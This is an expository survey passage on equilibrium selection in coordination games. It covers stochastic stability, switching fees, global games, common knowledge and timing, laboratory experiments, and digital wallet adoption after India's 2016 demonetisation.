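In the burning-money example, player 2 has to interpret player 1's decision not to burn money. Much simpler players would choose the best response to what others are doing now, and occasionally make a mistake. They would have no beliefs about players who choose later, so there would be no forward effect.

In the model of Mailath and colleagues, the action that currently earns more on average gains players in each period, and then each player may switch by mistake. With ten players in the running example at B = 0, R players earn more on average if there are at least four of them. Without mistakes, everyone then ends up on R, and otherwise everyone ends up on L. Both outcomes are conventions, meaning that everyone takes the same action and nobody wants to change.

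These players treat the current state as if it will last. Norman (2007), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, quotes Mailath and colleagues' defence that if only a few people change their actions at a time, what works today will probably keep working for a while. But the same inertia usually applies to the player herself. If everyone revises at the same rate and r/k is 0.5, she should still give later choosers 40 per cent of the weight in her decision. The defence is stronger for a player who can revise much more often than the others, or who is very impatient.

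### Counting mistakes

The group leaves all-L only if at least four of the ten players err in the same period, and it leaves all-R only if at least seven do. In the simplest version of the model, everyone adopts the more successful action in each period, and then each player independently ends up playing the other action with a small probability. The binomial formula gives the average time before the group leaves each state.

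| Chance of an error | Wait to leave all-L | Wait to leave all-R | Long-run share of time around L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 periods | 110,000 periods | 1 in 1,400 |
| 5% | 970 periods | 12 million periods | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1% | 500,000 periods | 860 billion periods | 1 in 1.7 million |

As errors become rarer, the share of time that the population spends at all-R approaches 100 per cent. Theorists call this outcome stochastically stable, or a long-run equilibrium. In a large population, about 40 per cent of the players must err at the same time to leave all-L, and about 60 per cent to leave all-R. Players need the same 40 per cent confidence to choose R and 60 per cent to choose L, so the risk-dominant convention is the harder one to leave. H. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 for players who respond to a sample of past play.

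"Selection" has a weaker meaning here than in the models with changing payoffs and rational players, where there is only one equilibrium. Here the population keeps returning to both conventions, and the model predicts only how it divides its time between them in the very long run. Finding everyone on L does not contradict the model, and the best forecast is that they will stay there next period.

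The prediction also depends on errors being equally likely at both conventions. Suppose each player errs with probability 1 in 100 when R is doing better, but only 1 in 10,000 when L is. Four simultaneous errors at all-L are then less likely than seven at all-R, and the population spends most of its time on L. Norman (2003), in *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia*, discusses a 1996 result that suitably chosen error rates can select any strict equilibrium. He replies that the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected if the chance of an error depends on how much it lowers the player's payoff and not on which action the player is leaving. In the example, an error lowers the payoff by 3 at all-R and only 2 at all-L. If players make errors less often when they would lose more, all-R becomes even harder to leave.

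### How long is the long run?

With 100 players instead of ten, 40 of them must err at once to leave all-L. If each errs with probability 5 per cent, the average wait is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ periods. Even at one period per second, that is more than 30 million times the age of the universe. Ellison concludes in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that when members of a large population are all equally likely to meet, historical factors largely determine what they play.

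He finds that evolution can be much faster when people interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose 100 players stand in a circle, and each responds only to the players on her left and right. At B = 0, R is the better action for anyone with at least one neighbour on R, because one half is above the 0.4 threshold. If two adjacent players switch to R by mistake, each gives the other a reason to stay. The players on either side switch in the next period, then the players beyond those, and R reaches the whole circle in 49 periods. With an error rate of 5 per cent, two adjacent players err together about once every four periods. A cluster of L players, by contrast, shrinks from its edges.

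The size of the population no longer matters much, because a larger circle has more places where R can start to spread. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) defines a population as reaching an outcome quickly if the expected wait stays below some fixed limit however large the population is. The paper also requires that the population leave the outcome slowly, since otherwise reaching it would mean little.

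They apply the test to a circle in which each player responds to her two neighbours and to two players picked at random from the whole population. The running example at B = 0 fits their assumptions, since a player picks R if at least two of these four are on R. Without errors, isolated clusters of R players now tend to disappear. Play still converges quickly to R if the error rate is above 6.5 per cent. At 10 per cent, for instance, the population quickly reaches a state with more than 85 per cent of players on R.

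Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, show that selection can be fast without any neighbours at all. In their model, each player responds to the whole population, but she errs less often when an error would cost her more. If a player picks R with probability 10 per cent when everyone else is on L, then in the running example her chance of picking R is

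1/(1 + 9^(1 − 2.5X)).

The chance that a player who revises picks R is 25 per cent when 20 per cent of players are on R, and 50 per cent when 40 per cent are. Early errors reduce the payoff lost by choosing R, so more players choose it by mistake. The chance of picking R exceeds the share of players on R until that share reaches about 95 per cent, so the share keeps rising until then. In a very large population, half the players are on R after about seven revisions each.

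The initial error rate has to exceed a critical level, which is about 6 per cent in this example. At 5 per cent, the share playing R stops rising at about 10 per cent, and in a large population any further spread again takes extremely long. Kreindler and Young prove that an initial error rate above about 12 per cent is enough, however small the risk-dominant action's advantage. Lower rates are enough when the advantage is larger, and for such cases they report typical waits of 20 to 50 revisions per person at a rate of about 5 per cent.

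This answers the objection because, with enough errors, there is no longer a resting point near all-L for the population to escape from. Whether 6 or 12 per cent is a plausible rate depends on what the errors represent. Kreindler and Young point out that the same equations describe people who never err but have different tastes, and that even modest differences in taste can make selection fast.

When errors are extremely rare, the pattern of contacts matters more. Kreindler and Young describe work by Montanari and Saberi in which close-knit local groups speed up the spread of a new action, while links between distant people slow it down. Diseases spread in the opposite way because one contact is enough to pass on an infection, whereas a person adopts a new standard only if enough of her contacts already use it.

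### Adding a switching fee

Norman adds a fee c for each change of action to the model of Mailath and colleagues. His players compare the fee with one period's gain, so they may refuse to pay a fee they would recover within two or three periods.

In a large population at B = 0, R's advantage is 5X − 2, so both actions earn the same when X is 0.4. This corresponds to the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks R with probability 0.4. Without a fee it is unstable, because one more R player is enough to send everyone towards R. With a fee of 0.5, nobody switches when X is between about 0.3 and 0.5, so in a population of 100, every state with 30 to 49 players on R becomes a resting point. Norman describes these states as short- to medium-run equilibria, since a population that starts among them may stay there for a long time.

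In the long run, the population still spends nearly all its time at all-R. One error is enough to move it from one resting point to the next, so it eventually drifts out of the middle range. Leaving all-L takes 30 simultaneous errors, while leaving all-R takes 51. R remains selected until the fee exceeds 3, the largest gain anyone can make by switching. Above that, nobody switches except by mistake, and no state is selected over any other.

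The fee also shortens the wait for R. Without it, the population needed 40 simultaneous errors to leave all-L. Now 30 simultaneous errors take it to the middle range, and the remaining errors can happen one at a time. In the population of ten with an error rate of 5 per cent, a fee of 0.5 cuts the average wait to leave all-L from 970 periods to about 140. The wait to leave all-R also falls, from 12 million periods to about two million. Norman suggests that political institutions may change in this way. A country may move from monarchy to democracy sooner if a king and a legislature can coexist for a while, because it does not have to make the whole change at once.

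This result depends on how errors arise. In a second version of the model, each player draws a new fee whenever she can revise. The fee is occasionally negative, perhaps because she enjoys novelty, and these negative draws replace errors. The risk-dominant action is still selected for many distributions of the fee, including the normal distribution. But a higher average fee now makes every switch less likely, including those that would start a move away from L. Norman finds that the fee still speeds up selection if everyone revises at once, the population is large and the average fee is small. If only one player revises at a time, the population has to pass through every intermediate state anyway, so the fee only slows it down.

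A fee that applies in one direction can change which action is selected. Suppose moving to R costs c and moving to L is free. At B = 0, leaving all-L still takes errors by about 40 per cent of the population. Leaving all-R now takes errors by only a fraction (3 − c)/5, because players who moved to L by mistake are reluctant to pay to return. If c is above 1, this fraction is below 40 per cent, and all-L is the long-run outcome.

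### Neighbours who pay to switch

Switching fees have a larger effect when people respond only to a few neighbours. In *Local Interactions under Switching Costs*, Jiang and Weidenholzer (2016) study Ellison's circle with the same fee for switching in either direction. When each player has two neighbours, the long-run outcome depends on three gains.

A player on L with one neighbour on R and one on L gains 0.5 by switching to R. If the fee is at most 0.5, R still spreads around the circle. If the fee is higher, this player stays on L, and neighbouring clusters of L and R players can persist indefinitely.

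A single R player among L players gains 2 by switching back, and a single L player among R players gains 3. If the fee is between 0.5 and 2, both return to the majority's action, but two adjacent players who err together do not. It therefore takes two errors to get from either convention to a mixture of clusters, and single errors can then lead to the other convention. Since neither convention is harder to leave, both are long-run equilibria. If the fee is between 2 and 3, a single R player keeps playing R, but a single L player switches back. It then takes one error to leave all-L and two to leave all-R, so all-R is again the only long-run equilibrium.

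For other payoffs, let a be what a player loses by being the only one to leave all-R, and b what she loses by being the only one to leave all-L, with a larger than b. The three thresholds are (a − b)/2, b and a. A fee below a can add all-L only if a is less than 3b. In the running example, B must therefore be below 0.75, where all-L gives everyone a higher payoff than all-R. A fee can thus help the population by preserving the better convention part of the time. In other games it can preserve a convention that is neither risk-dominant nor Pareto-dominant.

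The prediction can change back and forth more often when each player has four neighbours, two on each side. The table applies Jiang and Weidenholzer's conditions to the running example at B = 0, for a large enough circle.

| Fee c | Two neighbours | Four neighbours | Six or more neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | all-R | all-R | all-R |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | all-R and all-L | all-R and all-L | all-R |
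| 0.75 to 1.75 | all-R and all-L | all-R | all-R |
| 1.75 to 2 | all-R and all-L | all-R and all-L | all-R |
| 2 to 3 | all-R | all-R | all-R |
| above 3 | every state | every state | every state |

The alternation arises because the number of errors must be a whole number. With four neighbours and a fee of 0.6, three adjacent players must err before play leaves either convention. At a fee of 1, two errors are enough to leave all-L, but leaving all-R still takes three. At 1.9, two are enough in both cases. With six or more neighbours, leaving all-R always takes at least one error more than leaving all-L until the fee exceeds 3, so the tie never occurs.

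Jiang and Weidenholzer acknowledge that this pattern is an artefact of assuming that all errors are equally likely, and the exact ranges probably don't matter much. The loss of contagion is a more robust problem. With two neighbours and a fee between 0.5 and 2, the edge of an R cluster moves only when someone errs, and it is as likely to retreat as to advance. Selection was fast on Ellison's circle because R spread steadily.

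### Why inertia blurs this prediction

The fee makes the prediction less precise because it stops players from acting on small gains. On the circle, R spreads as players switch one after another, each gaining 0.5 per period by joining a neighbour. A fee of 0.6 stops the first player from switching, although she would recover it in the second period if her neighbours kept their actions. She also ignores the possibility that the next player will follow her, which would raise her gain further.

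In Frankel and Pauzner's model, by contrast, players have to wait for a chance to revise their action, but they then act on any gain, however small. The friction therefore does not interrupt the chain of reasoning that starts from the dominance regions.

Changing payoffs would not do the same for players who only react to current play. In a large population where everyone is on L, such players move to R only when B rises above 2, and they return only when it falls below −3. With a fee of 0.5, the limits become 2.5 and −3.5. Apart from errors, the starting point and path of B still determine a single outcome, but the outcome depends on history over a wider range of B. Rational players with short lock-in periods and free switching would switch at −0.5 in both directions.

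When players look ahead, the equilibrium can be unique even if switching is costly, as in an example by Frankel and Burdzy. That example also has a zone in which nobody switches, but its players take into account what others will do if B leaves the zone.

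## What changes when payoffs or past choices are hidden?

In the large-population models with timing frictions, everyone sees the current values of B and X. In practice, an engineering firm may have only its own estimate of how good program R is, and may have to guess how many of its partners already use R. Private estimates of B can leave a single equilibrium even if everyone chooses only once and simultaneously. If a player cannot see earlier choices, the backward effect on her depends on what she infers about them, and she may be wrong.

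### One choice, with private estimates of the payoffs

Suppose two players play the running example once, simultaneously, without seeing B. Each receives a private signal equal to B plus an error of at most 0.05 in either direction. Before the signals arrive, all values of B in a wide range are equally likely. Carlsson and van Damme introduced games of this kind, which are called global games.

The elimination again starts from the dominance regions. A player with a signal just below 2 picks R because the other's signal may well be above 2. The two signals differ by at most 0.1, so each round lowers the cutoff by less than 0.1, and it takes more than 25 rounds to approach −0.5. Elimination from both sides ends at −0.5 because a player at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to pick R or L, as in Matsui's sequence of players.

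The proof in Oyama's lecture notes, *Global Games* (2024), also covers players with different payoffs. When each player's signal is exactly at their own cutoff, each assigns some probability to the other's signal being above the other's cutoff. These two probabilities always add up to 1. Each player is indifferent at the cutoff only if this probability equals the confidence needed to choose R, so when signal errors are very small, both cutoffs lie close to the value of B at which the two required confidences add up to 1. If player 2 always gets 1 less from R than player 1 does, that value is zero. Player 1 then needs a confidence of 0.4 and player 2 needs 0.6, and his cutoff is slightly higher than hers.

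### When the form of the errors matters

Frankel and colleagues extend this result to any number of players and actions. They assume strategic complementarity, dominance regions at both ends, payoffs that change continuously with the parameter, and a minimum rate at which a higher parameter makes higher actions more attractive. As the errors shrink to zero, only one combination of strategies survives the elimination.

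Their proof shifts a copy of one limiting strategy until it touches the other, much as Frankel and Pauzner do with dividing lines. If every parameter value is equally likely beforehand, a player learns nothing from her signal about how far the other players' signals are from her own. Two players with different signals therefore expect the same actions from others if the strategies they expect others to follow are shifted apart by the difference between their signals. With other prior beliefs, this holds only approximately, and the approximation becomes exact as the signal errors vanish.

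Which strategies survive can depend on how the errors are distributed, even when the errors are tiny. Oyama reproduces Christian Basteck, Tijmen Daniëls and Frank Heinemann's summary of when this can happen.

| Number of players | Symmetric games | Asymmetric games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never with two or three actions each, possible with four | never if one player has only two actions, possible with three each |
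| 3 or more | never with two actions each, possible with three | possible even with two actions each |

The three-population game on which Matsui and Matsuyama's test failed also shows this dependence. Suppose one player from each population plays it once. As before, the three players get 2.4, 2.4 and 1 if all play R, they get 1, 1 and 5 if all play L, and they get nothing otherwise. Suppose also that these are the payoffs at the true value of a parameter that the players observe with tiny errors, and that higher values of the parameter favour R.

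The table shows what each player expects at their own cutoff in two cases. In the first, the three errors are independent and uniformly distributed. Players 1 and 2 use the same cutoff, and player 3's is higher by 30 per cent of the errors' full range. In the second, players 1 and 2 make almost the same error, perhaps because they read the same report, while player 3's error is independent. Player 3's cutoff is set so that player 1, at her own cutoff, thinks player 3 will play R with probability 25 per cent.

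| Errors | Player at the cutoff | Payoff from R | Payoff from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 or 2 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Independent | 3 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Nearly shared by 1 and 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Nearly shared by 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

With independent errors, everyone at the cutoff strictly prefers R, so all three cutoffs can move down together and the players end up on R. If the errors are nearly shared, everyone at the cutoff prefers L instead, and the players end up there.

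Frankel and colleagues give conditions under which the form of the errors does not affect which equilibrium is selected. These conditions are based on a generalisation of the potential functions that Hofbauer and Sorger used. As long as the assumptions hold, prior beliefs and payoffs at other parameter values never affect the selection in the limit.

### Other people's signals instead of later choosers

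Other players' signals in a global game play the same role as later choosers' payoffs in a model with timing frictions. A player whose signal is at the cutoff doesn't know which side of it the others' signals are on, just as a player on Frankel and Pauzner's dividing line doesn't know where B will be when others choose. But unlike the model with frictions, the static global game has no earlier choosers whose actions are already settled.

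At B = −0.5, an indifferent player's p is one half, and it is based only on a belief about someone choosing at the same time. Burdzy and colleagues also have to account for the known share of earlier choosers who play R.

A static game therefore cannot produce history dependence. When errors are tiny, players choose R above −0.5 and L below it, regardless of what they chose in an earlier game.

### Working out what others have chosen

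Hiding X makes little difference if everyone sees B and the equilibrium is unique. A firm that once knew X and has watched B since can work out which action people were choosing at each moment, and therefore X today. An error in the starting value also shrinks over time. If k = 0.1, an error of 0.2 about X ten years ago falls to about 0.07 today, unless it made the firm misjudge which side of the dividing line the population was on.

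With constant payoffs, the firm cannot do this calculation. Suppose B has stayed at zero, r/k is 0.5, and the firm last saw X ten years ago, when it was 0.3. X is now 0.74 if everyone has picked R since then, or 0.11 if everyone has picked L. Both paths were equilibria, so the firm must form a belief about the past as well as the future. In equilibrium this belief is correct, but if it were wrong, the firm could not tell from what it has seen.

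### Learning from a failed attack

When players cannot see payoffs, they may also learn about them from past play. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007), players can repeatedly attack a status quo, such as a currency peg or a government, and receive more information about its strength over time. The status quo collapses if enough of them attack together. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's 2004 working paper, *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, shows that several equilibria can arise under the same assumptions about information that guarantee a single one in the static game.

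As an example, let R mean attacking a regime and L mean staying out. An attacker pays 0.6 and receives 1 if the regime falls, which happens if the share of players who attack exceeds the regime's strength. A regime with strength below zero falls without any attack. If people can attack only once and have very precise private signals, regimes with strength below 0.4 fall. A player whose signal is at the cutoff for attacking considers every share of attackers equally likely, so she expects the share to exceed 0.4 with probability 0.6, and her expected payoff from a successful attack just covers her cost.

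Now suppose people first attacked when they had poor information and were fairly sure the regime was strong. Their attack would have brought down any regime weaker than 0.2, but this one survived. Everyone now knows that its strength is above 0.2 and that it will not fall by itself. The dominance region for attacking has disappeared, so nobody attacks if nobody expects others to.

If people later receive very precise private signals, a second attack that brings down regimes weaker than 0.4 is also an equilibrium. Someone whose signal is near 0.4 already knows the regime's strength is well above 0.2, so she learns nothing new from its survival. Both equilibria exist because survival rules out very weak regimes while the new signals make another attack worthwhile.

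Angeletos and colleagues find that a regime's strength may predict whether it will eventually fall, but not when or after how many attacks. Quiet phases, in which no attack is possible, can alternate with phases in which a large attack may occur, even though the regime's strength never changes.

These players are not locked in. Earlier attackers no longer affect anyone's payoff directly, so the past matters only through what people learn from it, and there is no backward effect in the usual sense.

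### A project that people can leave

Kováč and Steiner (2013), in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems*, study a game that has only one equilibrium even though players learn over time. A large population can join a project with two stages. Each player first receives a private signal of the project's quality and chooses between joining (R) and staying out (L). Between the stages, she receives a second private signal. Those who joined may then leave, but those who stayed out cannot join later. Nobody sees how many others joined.

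The right to leave can only make joining more attractive to one person deciding alone. When everyone has that right, each participant also has to worry that others will leave. Kováč and Steiner find the overall effect by comparing this project with one that participants cannot leave.

In one example, the first stage pays each participant q − 1 + e, where q is the project's quality and e is the share of the population that joins early. The second stage pays q − 1 plus the average of e and the share that stays. Suppose both signals are very precise, the second much more so than the first. Players then join when q is above 0.5 if nobody can leave, and when q is above about 0.43 if they can.

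At the lower cutoff, a player considers every value of e equally likely. If more than 76 per cent join, everyone stays for the second stage; otherwise, everyone leaves. She expects to lose 0.07 in the first stage and gain 0.07 in the second. If she could not leave, she would expect to lose 0.07 in each.

The effect reverses if early profits depend on how many people stay. Suppose the first-stage payoff is q − 1 plus the average of the early and late shares, and the second-stage payoff is q − 1 plus the late share.

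| Dependence between stages | Cutoff without exit | Cutoff with exit |
|---|---|---|
| Late profits depend on early participation | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Early profits depend on late participation | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second case, other players' right to leave threatens first-stage profits, which discourages a player from joining more than the player's own right to leave encourages it. Kováč and Steiner prove that the direction of these effects does not depend on the exact payoffs, as long as higher participation never lowers profits in either stage, though their result for the second case requires very precise signals. Both effects reverse if players can join late but cannot leave.

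When signals are very precise, players rarely use the right to leave, because almost all projects are clearly worth joining or clearly not. The right still changes the cutoff, because a player whose signal is at the cutoff has a substantial chance of using it.

The proof simplifies the calculation by valuing the second stage, for a player at the cutoff, as if she could not leave and every level of late participation were equally likely. In the first example, this includes cases in which fewer than 76 per cent stay, although she would leave if early participation were below that level. Including these cases does not change the value because their average profit is zero, which is the condition that makes a participant indifferent between staying and leaving.

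### When inferences about the past are wrong

A participant deciding whether to stay has to use her second signal to infer how many people joined early. Suppose the errors in the first signals were spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, and people joined if their signal was above 0.43. If the project's quality is 0.432, 60 per cent of people joined. A participant who estimates the quality at 0.434 will infer that 70 per cent joined, so an error of 0.002 about quality leads to an error of ten percentage points about past participation.

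Kováč and Steiner also consider players who see a noisy private measure of early participation and use it to infer the project's quality. With a suitable form of noise, the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule and better signals always favour participation is the same one as before. They cannot rule out other kinds of equilibria. They stress that private learning helps keep the equilibrium unique, whereas other models have several equilibria because everyone learns from the same prices, policies or past outcomes.

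The speed of learning also matters in *Inertial Coordination Games*, where players learn privately about a fixed payoff parameter and past play continues to affect payoffs. The risk-dominant action prevails in the long run only if learning is slow enough. When players learn quickly, their initial behaviour can persist, because a player with a very precise new signal can work out almost exactly what others did when their signals were poorer. The effect of past play on payoffs is then almost a known state again.

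Guimaraes and colleagues warn that dynamic global games are generally hard to solve and may have several equilibria. They cite a 2013 paper by Laurent Mathevet and Jakub Steiner for an easier class, in which players learn privately about a fixed parameter and repeatedly adjust their investments subject to frictions. Kováč and Steiner's shortcut also extends to longer sequences of choices, in which each decision limits what a player can do later.

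### Uncertainty about the time

Morris (2013), in *Coordination, Timing and Common Knowledge*, argues that timing frictions play much the same role in dynamic games as private signals do in static ones. He defines an event as effectively known to a player if she knew of it when she last had a chance to change her action. If B rises sharply this morning, every firm may see it, but a firm that last chose its software five years ago could not have taken it into account. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Morris attributes the results of dynamic coordination games to a lack of effective common knowledge of the time.

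Morris's earlier note, *Co-operation and Timing* (1995), shows that uncertainty about the time can matter a lot even if players can change actions whenever they like. Working takes effort, and it brings a benefit only while everybody works. Each player has a clock that starts at a random moment within some short interval, say one second. She can't see the other clocks or what anyone else is doing.

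Suppose that working lowers a player's payoff by 1 but adds 5 if everyone works, so a player works only if she thinks there is at least a one in five chance that all the others are working. If everyone plans to start when their own clock reads one minute, a player who reaches that time will find all the others working only if her clock is the slowest. With six players, the chance of this is one in six, so she waits a little longer. The others reason the same way, which rules out any starting time, and nobody ever works. This happens even though the first player to start would work without the others for less than a second. With five players or fewer, there is an equilibrium in which everybody always works. If the clocks agreed perfectly, a group of any size could start at any agreed time.

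Waiting does not solve the problem. After one second, a player knows that all the clocks have started, and after two seconds she knows that everyone knows this. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so common knowledge never arises. Morris concludes that since people do manage to coordinate, their ability to respond to what others do must be essential.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that the usual definition of common knowledge is too strict because it requires everyone to acquire it at the same instant. They define it by events instead of a single time. For example, when the sender sends a message, she knows that when the receiver gets it, he will know that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on.

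In their example, two generals want to attack a city together at sundown. At about noon, one learns that conditions are favourable and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one or two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Under the usual definition, they would not have common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, the first general has it when he sends the message and the second when he receives it, and it is an equilibrium for each to start preparing then.

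This does not help the workers in Morris's note, because a worker who starts before the others incurs a loss at every moment until they join her. The generals, by contrast, can start preparing at different times without any loss, provided both are ready by sundown.

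## Do people and markets behave as these models predict?

Most studies of coordination record people's actions but not their expectations about what later choosers will do. Researchers can see which program a firm buys and how many others already use it, but the purchase could reflect the firm's expectations, its response to current use, or habit. These studies are therefore better at showing that history matters than at showing why.

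### A cost that rises and falls

Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested whether a group's choice depends on how its payoffs reached their current level. He had 128 students at Purdue University play a minimum-effort game in 32 fixed groups of four for 60 rounds. In each round, all four students simultaneously chose high effort (R) or low effort (L), and R paid off only if everyone in the group chose it. When effort cost c, a student who chose R earned 6(1 − c) dollars if the other three also chose R, and 1.5 − 6c dollars otherwise. A student who chose L earned 1.5(1 − c) dollars whatever the others chose.

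With these payoffs, R is better exactly when the chance that all three others choose R is greater than c. At c = 0.5, R pays $3 if all three others choose it and loses $1.50 otherwise, while L pays $0.75 for certain. R is dominant when c is below 0, and L is dominant when c is above 1.

In half of the groups, the cost rose in steps from −0.05 to 1.05 and then fell back. In the other half, it began at 1.05, fell to −0.05 and then rose. Every group therefore played at c = 0.5 twice, for three rounds each time.

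| Groups | Cost when they reached 0.5 | Students choosing R | Group choices with all four on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rose first | rising (rounds 16–18) | 88% | 85% |
| Cost rose first | falling (rounds 45–47) | 71% | 56% |
| Cost fell first | falling (rounds 19–21) | 35% | 13% |
| Cost fell first | rising (rounds 45–47) | 72% | 69% |

The same game at the same cost produced 85 per cent coordination on R in one half and 13 per cent in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Temporarily lowering the cost raised coordination from 13 to 69 per cent in groups that had been coordinating poorly. If the students had given equal weight to every possible number of partners choosing R, as the Laplacian criterion requires, they would have chosen R only when c was below 0.25.

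This resembles the history dependence in Frankel and Pauzner's model but must have a different cause. Romero's students could all change their choice in every round, so nobody was locked in and there was no backward effect in the strict sense. Past play could matter only because it shaped what students expected of each other in the current round, or because they repeated their earlier choices. Romero recorded actions but not beliefs, so his data cannot separate these explanations.

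One result suggests that more than the current state affected students' choices. In the groups where the cost rose first, 66 per cent of students still chose R when the cost reached 0.99. They could gain about four cents by choosing R and lose more than four dollars, so R made sense only for someone at least 99 per cent sure that all three partners would choose it too. Some students may have been that sure, but others were perhaps just repeating their earlier choices.

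In the two rows of the table where the cost was falling, both sets of groups had recently faced costs above 1, where L is dominant, yet 56 per cent of group choices were R in one row and only 13 per cent in the other. The groups that did better had coordinated on R earlier in the session. In the models with timing frictions, the past matters only through the payoff parameter and the current state of play, but these students seem to have also drawn on their experience from earlier in the session.

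Romero himself explains the pattern with a model of noisy choice, in which players usually but not always take the better action. If everyone chooses R with probability s, then s has to satisfy

s = 1/(1 + e^(−4.5λ(s³ − c))),

where λ measures how strongly players respond to money. When λ is above 0.70, the equation has three solutions for some range of costs, and Romero assumes that a group stays near its current solution until that solution disappears. The condition on λ is mild. At 0.70, an advantage of one dollar makes a player choose the better action only 67 per cent of the time. The assumption about staying put does most of the work, and Romero does not derive it from what players expect in later rounds.

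He cites two earlier experiments with similar results. Weber found in 2006 that groups of 12 could coordinate on high effort if they started small and grew, but never if they started with 12 members. In the same year, Brandts and Cooper reported that groups given a temporary bonus kept some of their improvement after the bonus ended.

### Commitment, visibility and reaction times

Players can lead one another to a better outcome only if their choices are hard to reverse and easy to see. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested the first condition in a minimum-effort game. Their players could announce an action and gradually commit to it, much like players who revise their plans before a deadline. In theory, this leaves only the efficient outcome. It raised payoffs significantly in the laboratory, and groups did better than with several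 kinds of non-binding communication.

The comparison with non-binding messages is informative because both kinds of message reveal what a player intends, but only commitment adds the chance that an announced choice will still be in force at the end. That chance lets a player rely more on choices others have already announced and expect her own announcement to influence what they do next. The reported gains in payoffs and efficiency combine these two effects.

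*Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2011) tested whether seeing other players' choices helps groups coordinate. When players could watch everybody's choices in real time, almost all groups reached the Pareto-dominant outcome. When players could watch only their immediate neighbours on a circle, groups did no better than without any monitoring. One person's low effort spoils the result for everyone in this game, so seeing only two neighbours doesn't give a player enough information.

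Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, studied inertia in a timing game, not a coordination game. The inertia was the short delay before people react in continuous-time experiments. When Calford and Oprea removed this delay, people behaved very differently from how they behaved when the same game was played in separate periods. Restoring the delay eliminated the difference in some settings, as subgame perfect equilibrium predicts. Contrary to that theory, however, the effect depended on how long the delay was. With a long delay, people behaved as they did in separate periods, and as the delay shrank towards zero, their behaviour approached that in perfectly continuous time.

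In theory, even tiny shocks in Frankel and Pauzner's model, or a tiny fee in Lipman and Wang's, can select an equilibrium. Calford and Oprea attribute their finding to changes in strategic uncertainty as inertia shrinks, and something similar may happen in coordination games. If so, the theorems will describe behaviour better when frictions and shocks are large enough for people to notice.

Romero's students paid nothing to change their choice, so his experiment does not test the theory of switching fees. Lipman and Wang's game would be easy to run in a laboratory, with the fee set slightly above the threshold for a single outcome in some sessions and slightly below it in others.

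None of these four experiments can separate the forward effect from the backward effect. To separate them, an experimenter would have to lock players in for a known average time and vary the current state of play independently of the behaviour of later choosers, perhaps by using computer players with announced rules. At an impatience ratio of 0.5, raising the current share on R by 20 percentage points should influence a player as much as raising the share among later choosers by 30 points. A larger response to the current share would mean people look ahead less than the models assume.

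### India's cash shortage

Outside the laboratory, the closest test of a model with timing frictions comes from India. On the evening of 8 November 2016, the government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up 86.4 per cent of the value of cash in circulation. People could deposit them at a bank, but the banks did not have enough new notes to replace them, and cash in circulation fell by almost half in November. People could still use money in their bank accounts for electronic payments. The shortage was essentially over by February 2017.

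*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) follows shops in India that accepted payments through the country's largest digital wallet, a mobile phone app. Joining was free and required only a phone and a bank account. In November 2016 the government announced that most banknotes would no longer be legal tender. The number of transactions through the wallet grew by more than 150 per cent in the first week after the announcement, and use did not fall back when cash returned.

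Their model is a version of Frankel and Burdzy's and belongs to the class that Guimaraes and colleagues survey. Each firm uses either the wallet (R) or cash (L) and can switch free of charge at a rate of up to k. The profit from cash varies randomly around a normal level of 1. It tends to return to that level, but this tendency ends at some distant date because Frankel and Burdzy's uniqueness proof requires it to. The profit from the wallet rises with the share X of firms that use it. Firms adopt the wallet when the profit from cash is below a threshold, which is higher when more firms already use the wallet.

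Suppose cash suddenly becomes scarce and then recovers. If firms gain nothing from each other's use of a digital wallet, they adopt it for a while and then gradually return to cash. If they do gain, Crouzet and colleagues predict that the number of users stays higher, that new firms keep joining at a higher rate even after cash has recovered, and that both effects are stronger where more firms already used the wallet.

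To test these predictions, they used weekly records from May 2016 to June 2017 for about a million shops in 512 districts. They compared districts that suffered more and less from the cash shortage, because a simple before-and-after comparison could pick up anything else that changed in India at the time. New notes reached the public through certain bank branches, called currency chests, so cash returned sooner where banks with such branches held a large share of local deposits.

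In districts one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the value of wallet payments rose by 55 per cent more and the number of firms using the wallet by 20 per cent more. Firms kept adopting the wallet faster in these districts throughout the spring of 2017. Household spending fell temporarily in the same districts, so a local boom in demand is an unlikely explanation.

### How much did other users matter?

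The three patterns do not show how large the complementarity was. Crouzet and colleagues estimated its size by choosing the values of five parameters that made simulated districts most closely resemble the real ones.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Initial fall in profits from cash | 21.5% |
| Profit from the wallet compared with cash in normal times, if nobody else uses it | 2.6% lower |
| The same, if every firm uses it | 3.6% higher |
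| Average wait for a chance to switch | 6 months |
| Fall in cash needed to start adoption where there are no users | 14.2% |

A permanent fall of 2.6 per cent in the profit from cash would make a firm with no fellow users indifferent between cash and the wallet. The threshold is much higher for a temporary shortage because half of the shortage was expected to disappear within a month, while a firm that switched would keep the wallet for six months on average. With later dates discounted at the rate r + k, the shortage averages less than a fifth of its initial size over that time, so the initial fall in profit has to be more than five times as large as a permanent one.

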